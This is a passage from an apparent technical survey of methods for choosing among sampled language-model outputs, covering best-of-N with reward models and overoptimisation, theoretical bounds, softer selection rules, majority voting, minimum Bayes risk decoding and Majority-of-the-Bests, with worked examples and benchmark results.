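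People and AI systems have since solved more of them, reaching 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's regularly updated results page. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A Lean proof is valid regardless of how many other attempts failed, but nobody can work out a success rate or a cost per solution without knowing that number.

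## Chat answers picked by a learned reward model

No program can establish which of sixteen drafts of a condolence letter is best, so a developer may use best-of-N with a reward model to pick one. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, which may be one that the reward model badly overrates. Such errors can do more harm than false acceptances in pass-or-fail checks, which make the success rate level off as N grows. With a reward model, the answers that users receive can get worse beyond some N, even as their scores keep rising.

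### Why the top score overstates quality

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores are right on average and have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner of best-of-16 therefore has an expected score of about 2.50 but an expected quality of only about 1.25.

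The other half of the score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula for normal quality and normal errors. With both means at zero, it is

expected quality = score · V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of quality and W is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, half of any score is quality. If the errors have three times the variance, only a quarter is.

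Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Selection still helps. In the example, the winner is 1.25 standard deviations better than a single draw, compared with 1.77 for a perfect selector. Its true quality is higher than a fresh draw's about 83% of the time, while its score is higher 94% of the time.

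A developer who knows both variances can correct the forecast by halving the winner's score. But halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the selector still picks the same answer. The correction can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, an answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.0.

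Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones almost never occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. As a simple example, suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers exactly and gives the other 1% a score of 10 regardless of quality. The answers in that 1% are of average quality. The table compares this case with normal errors.

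| N | Normal errors: winner's score | Normal errors: winner's quality | Rare huge errors: winner's score | Rare huge errors: winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.99 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 5.98 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 9.45 | 0.22 |

With 16 draws, the reward model with rare huge errors is the better selector, because 85% of candidate sets contain no overrated answer. With 256 draws, 92% of sets contain at least one, and the top-scoring answer in those sets is no better than a random draw. True quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the problem, because the model would score about 99% of them correctly.

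### Measuring the rise and fall

Under the normal-error formula, expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that with real reward models, quality rose and then fell as the score increased. They concluded that either the errors violate the formula's assumptions or something other than random noise is involved.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the standard of true quality, because measuring such a curve with human annotators would have taken a very large number of judgements. They sampled pairs of answers and labelled the one the gold model scored higher as better. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they used a proxy to select the winners in best-of-N sampling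 and the gold model to grade them.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the generator's average gold score is set to zero, the winner's average gold score closely followed the curve

R = d · (α − β · d)

α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly errors reduce it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak has a height of 1 and occurs at a divergence of 4 nats, or N ≈ 147. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to N ≈ 1,400 but is only a quarter higher. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of N, a modest improvement in the reward model can greatly increase the optimal number of draws while adding little quality.

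The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with N up to 60,000. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly in line with its logarithm, and larger proxies gave better gold scores overall. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

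More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model stood in for human judges. The proxy models and the gold model shared an architecture. If they also made the same mistakes, the gold scores would be higher than human ratings of the same answers.

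Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose that each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and that the developer has D comparisons. For any selector with a divergence of at most K nats,

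gain in quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pD)})

The data limit the gain because D comparisons involve at most 2D different answers, of which about 2pD are relevant to the prompt, and give no information about any others. The best of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so even perfect knowledge of those 2pD answers yields an average gain of at most σ√(2 log(2pD)). With pD = 1,000 the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and ten times as much data raises it to 4.5.

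Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. For best-of-N, N can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. An N larger than that adds risk without further gain.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. It also fit better than linear or square-root growth in the amount of data, but this is weak evidence for the formula because both grow much faster than it does. The theory treats the quality of every answer as independent, whereas a trained reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones. The fraction p only crudely accounts for this, and a developer has no obvious way to measure it.

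### A falling curve on school mathematics

In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, published in October 2026, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues reported the same rise and fall on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong and no gold model is needed. They sampled 512 answers to each of the 1,319 test questions, using three generators, and selected among them with OASST-RM-2.1, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. As N increased, the average score of the selected answers kept rising for every generator, but accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was highest at N = 1, so selecting among more answers with this reward model reduced it.

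A second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave very different results, though it is only slightly larger (1.7 billion parameters). The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single draw to best-of-256.

| Generator | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

The best N for one pair of generator and reward model can therefore be harmful for another. The scores alone don't show which case applies, so the developer needs some answers of known quality. Labelling every candidate for many prompts would reveal the whole curve but is expensive. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a method that needs only one labelled answer per prompt.

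A developer can estimate the accuracy of best-of-N by reweighting labelled answers. Best-of-N multiplies the frequency of an answer by N · u^(N−1), where u is the share of the model's answers to that prompt that score below it. To estimate u for a labelled answer, the developer samples and scores more answers to the same prompt, without labelling them. The developer then weights each label by N · u^(N−1) and takes the weighted average. For N = 16, an answer that outscores 95% of the others gets a weight of about 7.4. The same data can be reweighted for any other N.

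For large N, nearly all the weight falls on the few prompts whose labelled answer ranks near the top. At N = 256, the 3,973 labelled prompts in the study were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones. To reduce this noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts whether an answer is correct. Their estimate for each prompt is the predicted accuracy of the best-of-N winner, plus the prompt's weight times the difference between the actual and predicted labels. On average, this second term removes any bias in the predictions.

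The simplest rule is to choose the N with the highest estimated accuracy. A more cautious rule is to calculate a lower confidence bound on each candidate N's improvement over a single draw, with the bounds set low enough to hold for all candidates at once, and choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the probability that this choice is worse than a single draw is at most about 5%.

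In 100 repetitions with Qwen and OASST, where every N above 1 is harmful, the simple rule chose a harmful N 73 times and lost 0.82 points on average. The cautious rule chose one 14 times and lost 0.19 points on average. Its 14% rate of harmful choices is still above 5%, probably because the confidence intervals were too narrow for large N. At N = 256, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 75 to 90% of the time, depending on the models.

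Caution reduces the gain when the reward model is good. For Gemma with Skywork, the simple rule gained 22.9 points and the cautious rule 20.6, compared with 23.7 for always using 256 draws. Without the predictive model, the cautious rule was harmful only once in 100 repetitions with Qwen and OASST, but with Qwen and Skywork it gained 0.4 of the available 3.1 points.

### Is best-of-N the right rule?

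Even with the best possible N, another rule for choosing from the same scores might do better than best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can fall well short of the best possible rule. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is essentially optimal when N is chosen well.

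Both analyze how far a selection rule falls short of a *comparator*, an imagined better source of answers to the same prompt. In both, the rule may sample from the generator and use the scores, but it has no access to the true quality of any answer.

Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall in expected true quality. They assume that the scores have a small squared error ε², which is the average of (score − true quality)² over the generator's ordinary answers. The result also depends on a number C, the average over the comparator's answers of how many times more likely the comparator is to write each one than the generator is. C is large if the comparator relies on answers that the generator seldom writes. Huang and colleagues call it coverage, but it isn't the coverage defined earlier. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and N large enough, their upper limit on the shortfall of best-of-N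 is, up to a constant factor,

C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

The term with C shrinks as N grows, because more draws make the set more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The term √N · ε grows because selection favours answers with large errors. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the average squared error among its winners is at most N · ε², and the average error is at most √N · ε.

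If ε = 0.001 and C = 1, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, both parts equal 0.01 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the search part shrinks to 0.0001, but the error part grows to 0.1. The best N therefore leaves a shortfall of around 0.01, or ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for any rule is of order ε, or 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N there are cases where best-of-N falls short by roughly ε^(2/3), even though C is small. They also give a rule based on the chi-squared divergence with a shortfall of order √C · ε, which matches the lower limit.

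Best-of-N reaches the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if there is a fixed limit on how many times more likely the comparator makes any answer than the generator does. Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition. If the generator is correct with probability p, a comparator that returns only the generator's correct answers, in their original proportions, makes each of them exactly 1/p times as likely. Huang and colleagues' result against best-of-N therefore mainly concerns tasks with many degrees of quality, such as open-ended chat.

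Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is the wrong assumption for such tasks, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error greatly but doesn't change which answers best-of-N picks. They also note, as Gui and colleagues did, that comparisons show only how answers rank. They therefore assume a small *pairwise error* δ, which is the probability that the scores and true quality rank two random answers from the generator differently, with a disagreement about a tie counting half. They measure the shortfall in win rate against a fresh draw, judging wins by true quality.

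Let E(M) be the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the generator's. If the comparator never makes an answer more than 20 times as likely, E(20) = 0. Up to a constant factor, Sriraman and Block's upper limit on the shortfall of best-of-N is

N · δ · log(1/δ) + E(N / log(1/δ))

They also prove that no rule can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the lowest value of M · δ + E(M) over all M, again up to a constant. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N matches this bound except for logarithmic factors. When δ is 0.001, log(1/δ) is about 7, so "optimal" here describes how the shortfall scales, not its exact size.

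The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions and measure different things. Either kind of error can be small when the other is large. Multiplying perfect scores by ten makes ε large but leaves δ at zero. Tiny errors in the scores can reverse the order of many pairs of nearly equal answers even though ε stays small.

The papers also differ in whether they measure average quality or win rate, which matters just as much. Suppose ordinary answers have a quality below 1, so a rule that always returns an answer of quality 1 beats all of them. A rule that returns quality 1 in 99% of cases and quality 100 in the other 1% has the same win rate but about twice the average quality. Huang and colleagues' hard cases involve rare answers whose quality greatly affects the average but barely affects the win rate. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up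 to a constant factor, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

For a developer, the choice depends on whether the size of a mistake matters. A win rate counts a reply with dangerous medical advice as one lost comparison, the same as a reply that is slightly too wordy. Expected quality captures the difference but requires a numerical scale that comparisons alone cannot supply. Each paper's preferred rule may also do badly by the other paper's measure. Sriraman and Block prove that a small δ puts no useful limit on the loss in expected quality, and that the chi-squared rule can lose many times more win rate than their own rule.

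In both papers, the error terms in the bounds, √N · ε and N · δ, grow without limit as N increases, and drawing more samples can make best-of-N worse. But these are worst-case bounds, and they don't show where the decline begins. For example, if the scoring errors are normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, the scores misrank a quarter of all pairs. The bound on the win rate is then uninformative by N = 4, where N · δ reaches 1, yet expected quality is still rising at N = 256.

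### Rules that select less sharply

In best-of-N, the number of draws also determines how strongly the method favours high scores. A developer who lowers N to avoid overoptimisation therefore samples fewer answers too. The alternatives below control the strength of selection with a separate setting. The table shows how they would choose among four candidates with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6.

| Rule | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 6 |
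|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 1 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 93.0% |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 2 | 5.7% | 9.4% | 15.5% | 69.4% |
| Chi-squared rule, β = 1 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Chi-squared rule, β = 2 | 0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| Random choice from the top half | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

**Soft best-of-N** picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). It handles small scoring errors better than huge ones because the exponential strongly favours extreme scores. In the example with rare scores of 10, a single overrated answer among 256 candidates gets about 98% of the probability at λ = 1. At λ = 5 it gets only about 3%, but the other answers picked are then only 0.2 standard deviations better than a random draw.

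**The chi-squared rule** of Huang and colleagues uses weights that grow in a straight line. Its steps are:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) over the candidates equals 1. With β = 1, the cut-off for the four scores above is 2.5.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − c)/β). The candidates scoring 3 and 6 get weights of 0.5 and 3.5, and the others get zero.
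4. Go through a set of draws one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first accepted answer, or one more ordinary draw if none passes.

The rule approximates the distribution that maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence. This divergence grows with the square of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, so it heavily penalises large increases. Once N is large enough for the chosen β, further draws cannot push the shortfall above the proven limit. To reach the best rate, the rule needs more draws than tuned best-of-N, about 1,000 instead of 100 in the example with ε = 0.001.

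Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared rule with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and up to 8,192 draws per question. On GSM8K with an OASST reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the chi-squared rule raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With ArmoRM, the largest of the four reward models, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared rule by 12.4%. These comparisons used the best β for the chi-squared rule but a fixed N for best-of-N, so they show that the rule is safer when N is far too large, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

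**The proximity penalty** of Jinnai, Morimura, Ariu and Abe also takes account of what the answers say, by adding β times each answer's average similarity to the other candidates to its score. The answer with the highest total wins. Suppose that the candidates scoring 1, 2 and 3 have an average similarity of 0.8 and the one scoring 6 has 0.2. With β = 6, the totals are 5.8, 6.8, 7.8 and 7.2, so the answer scoring 3 wins. The penalty makes unusual answers less likely to win, whether the reward model overrates them or they really are better. It offers no protection when most candidates share the flaw that the reward model overrates. A developer can also use agreement by holding a vote among the winners of several best-of-N rounds.

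**Random choice from the top fraction** is Sriraman and Block's own proposal. The developer fixes a strength M, draws N answers, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 16, the rule is ordinary best-of-16 when N = 16. With 160 draws it picks from the top ten, and with 1,600 from the top hundred. Extra draws only make the estimate of the top sixteenth more precise. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is at most

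E(M) + M · δ + 1/N

In this limit, N appears only in a part that shrinks, so the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The rule also uses only the order of the scores, so an implausibly high score has no more influence than any other score in the top group.

Weaker selection helps only if the highest scores are unreliable, as the two examples of scoring errors show. With rare scores of 10 and M = 16, overrated answers make up 16% of the top sixteenth. As N grows, the expected quality of the answer this rule returns settles at about 1.71, whereas best-of-N peaks at about 1.53 and then falls towards zero. With normal errors, the rule's expected quality settles at 1.39, while best-of-N reaches 2.00 at N = 256 and is still improving.

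The guarantee is also weaker when the opponent is another model, as in benchmarks that compare each reply with one from GPT-4. Most of the limit then grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of giving an answer to the generator's. L may be enormous if a strong opponent writes answers that the generator almost never would. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a developer can tune N. Their rule also needs tuning, because the right M depends on the reward model's errors, which a developer needs answers of known quality to estimate.

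## Answers picked by agreement among the samples

Mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions have short final answers, so a selector can simply count how often each one occurs in the candidate set. It needs no checker, reward model or labelled data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method for solutions that a model reasons out step by step. The developer draws N solutions, extracts the final answer aᵢ from each, and returns

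argmax over a of Σ 1[aᵢ = a], for i from 1 to N

where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if solution i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. The method is usually called self-consistency or majority voting, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% with greedy decoding. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model gave to the solution did no better (74.1%), because the model gave nearly all its solutions similar probabilities.

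### The vote finds the most likely answer

As the number of samples N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability in a single draw. The winner is then almost certainly the generator's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. Over many problems, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling.

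Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The other 15% of its answers all differ from each other, and the selector breaks ties at random.

| N | Vote is correct | At least one sample is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 41.5% | 78.4% |
| 10 | 43% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 29% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4% | over 99.9% |

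Accuracy rises slightly at first because the scattered answers rarely get a second vote. After that, extra samples mostly make the wrong 45% answer more likely to win, and accuracy tends to zero.

A correct answer can win with much less than half of the votes if the errors are scattered. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) give an example in which each of 16 samples is correct with probability 0.3, wrong with probability 0.6, and unusable with probability 0.1. If all the wrong samples give the same answer, the vote is correct 7.4% of the time. If they are spread evenly over 32 different answers, the vote is correct 88.7% of the time. In Bay and Yearick's analysis of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500, the correct answer was the most common one for 45% of problems, but it made up more than half of the samples for only 20%.

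A developer can therefore make a vote more accurate by making the samples' errors less alike, even if single answers get no better. Li and Li tested this on a word-sorting task by rearranging the input independently for each call. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's vote rose by 21.1 percentage points, while the accuracy of its single answers hardly changed.

### Samples as jurors

The Condorcet jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting a majority. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), it assumes that there are two options and that voters choose independently, each with the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of three voters is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.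 But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

A majority vote among a language model's samples is reliable on a yes-or-no question only if each sample is more likely right than wrong on that question, not just on average across questions. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of questions and with probability 0.15 on the other 40%, so its average accuracy is 60%. With many samples, the vote is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy is still about 60%. By contrast, a large jury whose members were each right 60% of the time on every question would almost never be wrong.

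Samples from one model can be independent and still agree on a wrong answer. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions on the same problems and found almost no dependence between samples for a given problem (a correlation of about 0.0007). But every sample comes from the same distribution, so if that distribution favours a wrong answer, every sample is biased towards it. Human jurors, by contrast, may know different things, so one juror's knowledge can make up for another's mistake.

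Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine LLM judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these nine judges, it gives about 2.2 votes.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

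Self-consistency does not always become more accurate with more samples. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), Chen, Davis and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to classify 500 factual claims as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence. As the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000, the accuracy of the vote rose and then fell. On one question, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so more calls made the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still repeats the common claim that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples.

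Chen and colleagues attribute the curve to a mixture of easy questions, whose most likely answer is correct, and hard ones, whose most likely answer is wrong. Voting improves accuracy on the easy questions and lowers it on the hard ones, and the two changes can happen at different speeds. For example, a model might answer two-option questions correctly with probability 0.85 on half of a test and 0.40 on the other half. Its overall accuracy is then 62.5% with one draw, 64.6% with three and 51% with 101, and it approaches 50% as the number of draws grows. The vote on the easy questions is nearly settled after a few draws, but accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling for much longer because their two options are closer in probability.

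If α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a correct draw on easy and hard ones, the best number of draws in such a case is approximately

N = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

This gives 3.96 for the example, where three and five draws are almost equally good. Real tests contain questions of many difficulty levels, so Chen and colleagues instead fit a curve to the accuracy measured at a few values of N and use it to predict accuracy at other values.

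Voting can raise average accuracy even while lowering accuracy on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from each of two small models. Compared with a single draw, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than the losses. Many of the questions where accuracy fell were ones the models usually got wrong anyway, so the drop was often small.

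To decide which questions needed a full vote, Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer after eight samples if at least 75% of them agreed, and drawing the full set of samples otherwise. This reduced the average number of samples to about 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but didn't improve accuracy. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, the leading answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but on hard questions the model may consistently give a wrong answer.

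### The infinite-sample limit and when to stop

Voting works much better for models whose most likely answer is usually correct. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimated the accuracy of a vote with unlimited samples for 11 open-weight models, using at least 80 answers to each problem. The table compares the accuracy of a single draw with this limit for three of the models.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 |
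|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% → 90.0% | 64.2% → 72.2% | 92.8% → 96.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% → 83.3% | 65.8% → 72.7% | 87.8% → 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% → 90.0% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 95.4% → 96.0% |

Accuracy with unlimited voting was above single-draw accuracy for every model and benchmark reported. But for the Qwen model on GPQA Diamond, unlimited voting would add only 1.2 points. The model's most likely answer is wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, and adding votes will not correct those.

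Mixing models can change which answer is most likely. Suppose that model A gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the wrong answer W 45% of the time, while model B gives the correct answer 30% of the time, another wrong answer V 40% of the time, and W 10% of the time. The correct answer would lose a vote among samples from either model alone. If the developer draws half of the samples from each model, the correct answer has a probability of 35%, while W has 27.5% and V has at most 27.5%, so the correct answer wins.

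Komiyama and colleagues choose each model's proportion in the mixture to maximise the number of test problems on which the correct answer is the most common. On AIME 2025, a mixture of GPT-OSS-20B (90.0% alone) and a Nemotron model (about 73%) reached 93.3%. AIME has 30 problems, so the mixture solved one more than GPT-OSS. A fairer test is to choose the proportions on one year's problems and apply them to the next year's. In 106 of 165 three-model combinations, the mixture chosen on AIME 2024 matched or beat its best member on AIME 2025.

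Nobody can draw infinitely many samples, so Komiyama and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early. After each draw, the method simulates many answer distributions consistent with the votes so far, leaving some probability for answers that have not yet appeared. Let P be the share of these distributions in which the current leader is the most likely answer, and s the number of different answers seen. Sampling stops when s · P/(1 − P) reaches a chosen threshold, or after a maximum number of draws. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, an average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched that of a fixed hundred.

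The number of draws needed to establish which answer is most probable grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in probability between the two leading answers. A gap of 5 percentage points takes about a hundred times as many draws as a gap of 50. In the example with 40% and 45%, the rule would use the extra draws to confirm a wrong answer.

Li and Li use a stricter rule that stops only when the remaining calls cannot change the winner, for example when the leader is seven votes ahead and six calls remain. With a limit of 16 calls, it avoided 28 to 30% of them. Komiyama and colleagues' rule can stop much sooner, but it may stop before the answer that would win the full vote has taken the lead.

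### Voting on texts that are never identical

Sixteen translations of a paragraph will probably all differ, so each would get one vote. Wang and colleagues suggested that self-consistency could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of agreement between two answers. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from speech recognition and machine translation, uses such a measure. If u(y, y′) is the usefulness of answer y when y′ is the right one, the method returns

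argmax over y in the candidate set of (1/N) · Σ u(y, yⱼ), for j from 1 to N

"Minimum Bayes risk" refers to minimising the expected loss, which is the same as maximising the expected usefulness. In principle, expected usefulness is an average over every answer the model could write, weighted by each answer's probability. That average is impossible to compute for translation, so systems estimate it from samples, as *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) does. Each of the N samples is a candidate answer and is also used to score the candidates. If the usefulness score is 1 for identical final answers and 0 for different ones, a candidate's total score is the number of samples with the same final answer, and the method reduces to majority voting.

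Suppose that a model translates the German sentence "Der Hund schläft im Garten" three times:

- A: The dog sleeps in the garden
- B: The dog is sleeping in the garden
- C: The dog is asleep in the yard

A simple measure of usefulness is twice the number of words that two translations share, divided by the total number of words in both. A and B share five words ("the" twice, "dog", "in" and "garden") and have 13 in total, so u = 10/13, or 0.77.

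| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.77 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.78 |

B wins because it has the most in common with the others. C comes last, although "asleep in the yard" may be just as good a translation. The method favours typical answers, so it protects against a mistake in one sample but not against a mistake in most of them. The proximity penalty described earlier uses the same kind of average similarity. With 100 candidates and a symmetric measure, either method compares 4,950 pairs.

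The chosen answer depends heavily on how the samples are compared. Counting shared words misses the similarity between "sleeping" and "asleep", so translation researchers also use learned metrics. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) applies the method to finding errors in translations.

Using the same metric to choose a translation and to grade it makes the improvement look larger than it is, for the same reason that the winning score in best-of-N overstates quality. Averaging over many samples does not remove this bias if the metric overrates a certain style no matter which samples it is compared with. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) addresses this problem. Human raters or a metric with different errors give a fairer test.

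### Voting among best-of-N winners

In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) combine majority voting, which ignores scores, with best-of-N, which ignores agreement. They noticed that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model often gives different answers when repeated with new samples. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being correct. If the answer that best-of-N gives most often is correct, returning that answer every time is better than running best-of-N once.

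Repeating best-of-N with new samples is expensive, so their method, Majority-of-the-Bests, reuses the same ones:

1. Draw N solutions and score each with a reward model.
2. Pick m of them at random, with replacement, so that the same solution may appear more than once.
3. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring solution in this subset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and return the answer that wins most often.

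The random subsets can be replaced by a formula. If no scores are tied, the solution with the i-th highest score wins a subset with probability

((N − i + 1)/N)^m − ((N − i)/N)^m

The method is therefore a weighted vote whose weights depend only on the order of the scores. The table shows an invented example with N = 10 and m = 3.

| Final answer | Places in the score ranking | Votes | Share of subsets won |
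|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1, 10 | 2 | 27.2% |
| 12 | 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 44.7% |
| 15 | 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 28.1% |

Best-of-N returns 17, a majority vote returns 15, and Majority-of-the-Bests returns 12, which has both high scores and some agreement.

The subsets must be much smaller than the full set. With m = N, the top-scoring solution appears in about 63% of subsets and wins every one of those, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-N. With N = 128 and m = 11, it wins only about 8% of subsets, which limits the damage from one badly overrated solution. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to about √N or try several sizes and pick the one where the distribution of winners changes least from one size to the next. In their comparisons, both methods were nearly as accurate as using the best m.

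Majority-of-the-Bests was tested against best-of-N on five benchmarks, with three generators, two reward models and up to 128 samples per question. It beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table shows four of the 30, with N = 128 and m set by the procedure.

| Generator and reward model | Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | MATH500 | 51.55% | 60.65% | 62.90% |
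| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | MATH500 | 63.95% | 66.40% | 69.95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | MMLU-Pro chemistry | 49.00% | 52.50% | 56.45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | CommonsenseQA | 77.70% | 76.20% | 77.40% |

Voting alone gained nine points over best-of-N in the first row, so it accounts for part of Majority-of-the-Bests' advantage. A simpler method, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, also reached 62.90% in that row. But it scored only 54.90% on CommonsenseQA, where Majority-of-the-Bests was within the margin of error of best-of-N.

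The method helps most when the generator and the reward model are good enough to make the correct answer the most frequent winner, but too weak for best-of-N to find it reliably. If the most frequent winner is wrong, the method returns it almost every time, whereas best-of-N might still be right by chance. The method also does badly when correct answers are rare and the reward model is accurate. Suppose one of 128 solutions is correct and has the highest score. Best-of-128 returns it, but the correct solution wins only 8% of subsets of size m = 11, and any wrong answer that wins more will beat it.

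## Answers compared two at a time by a language model judge

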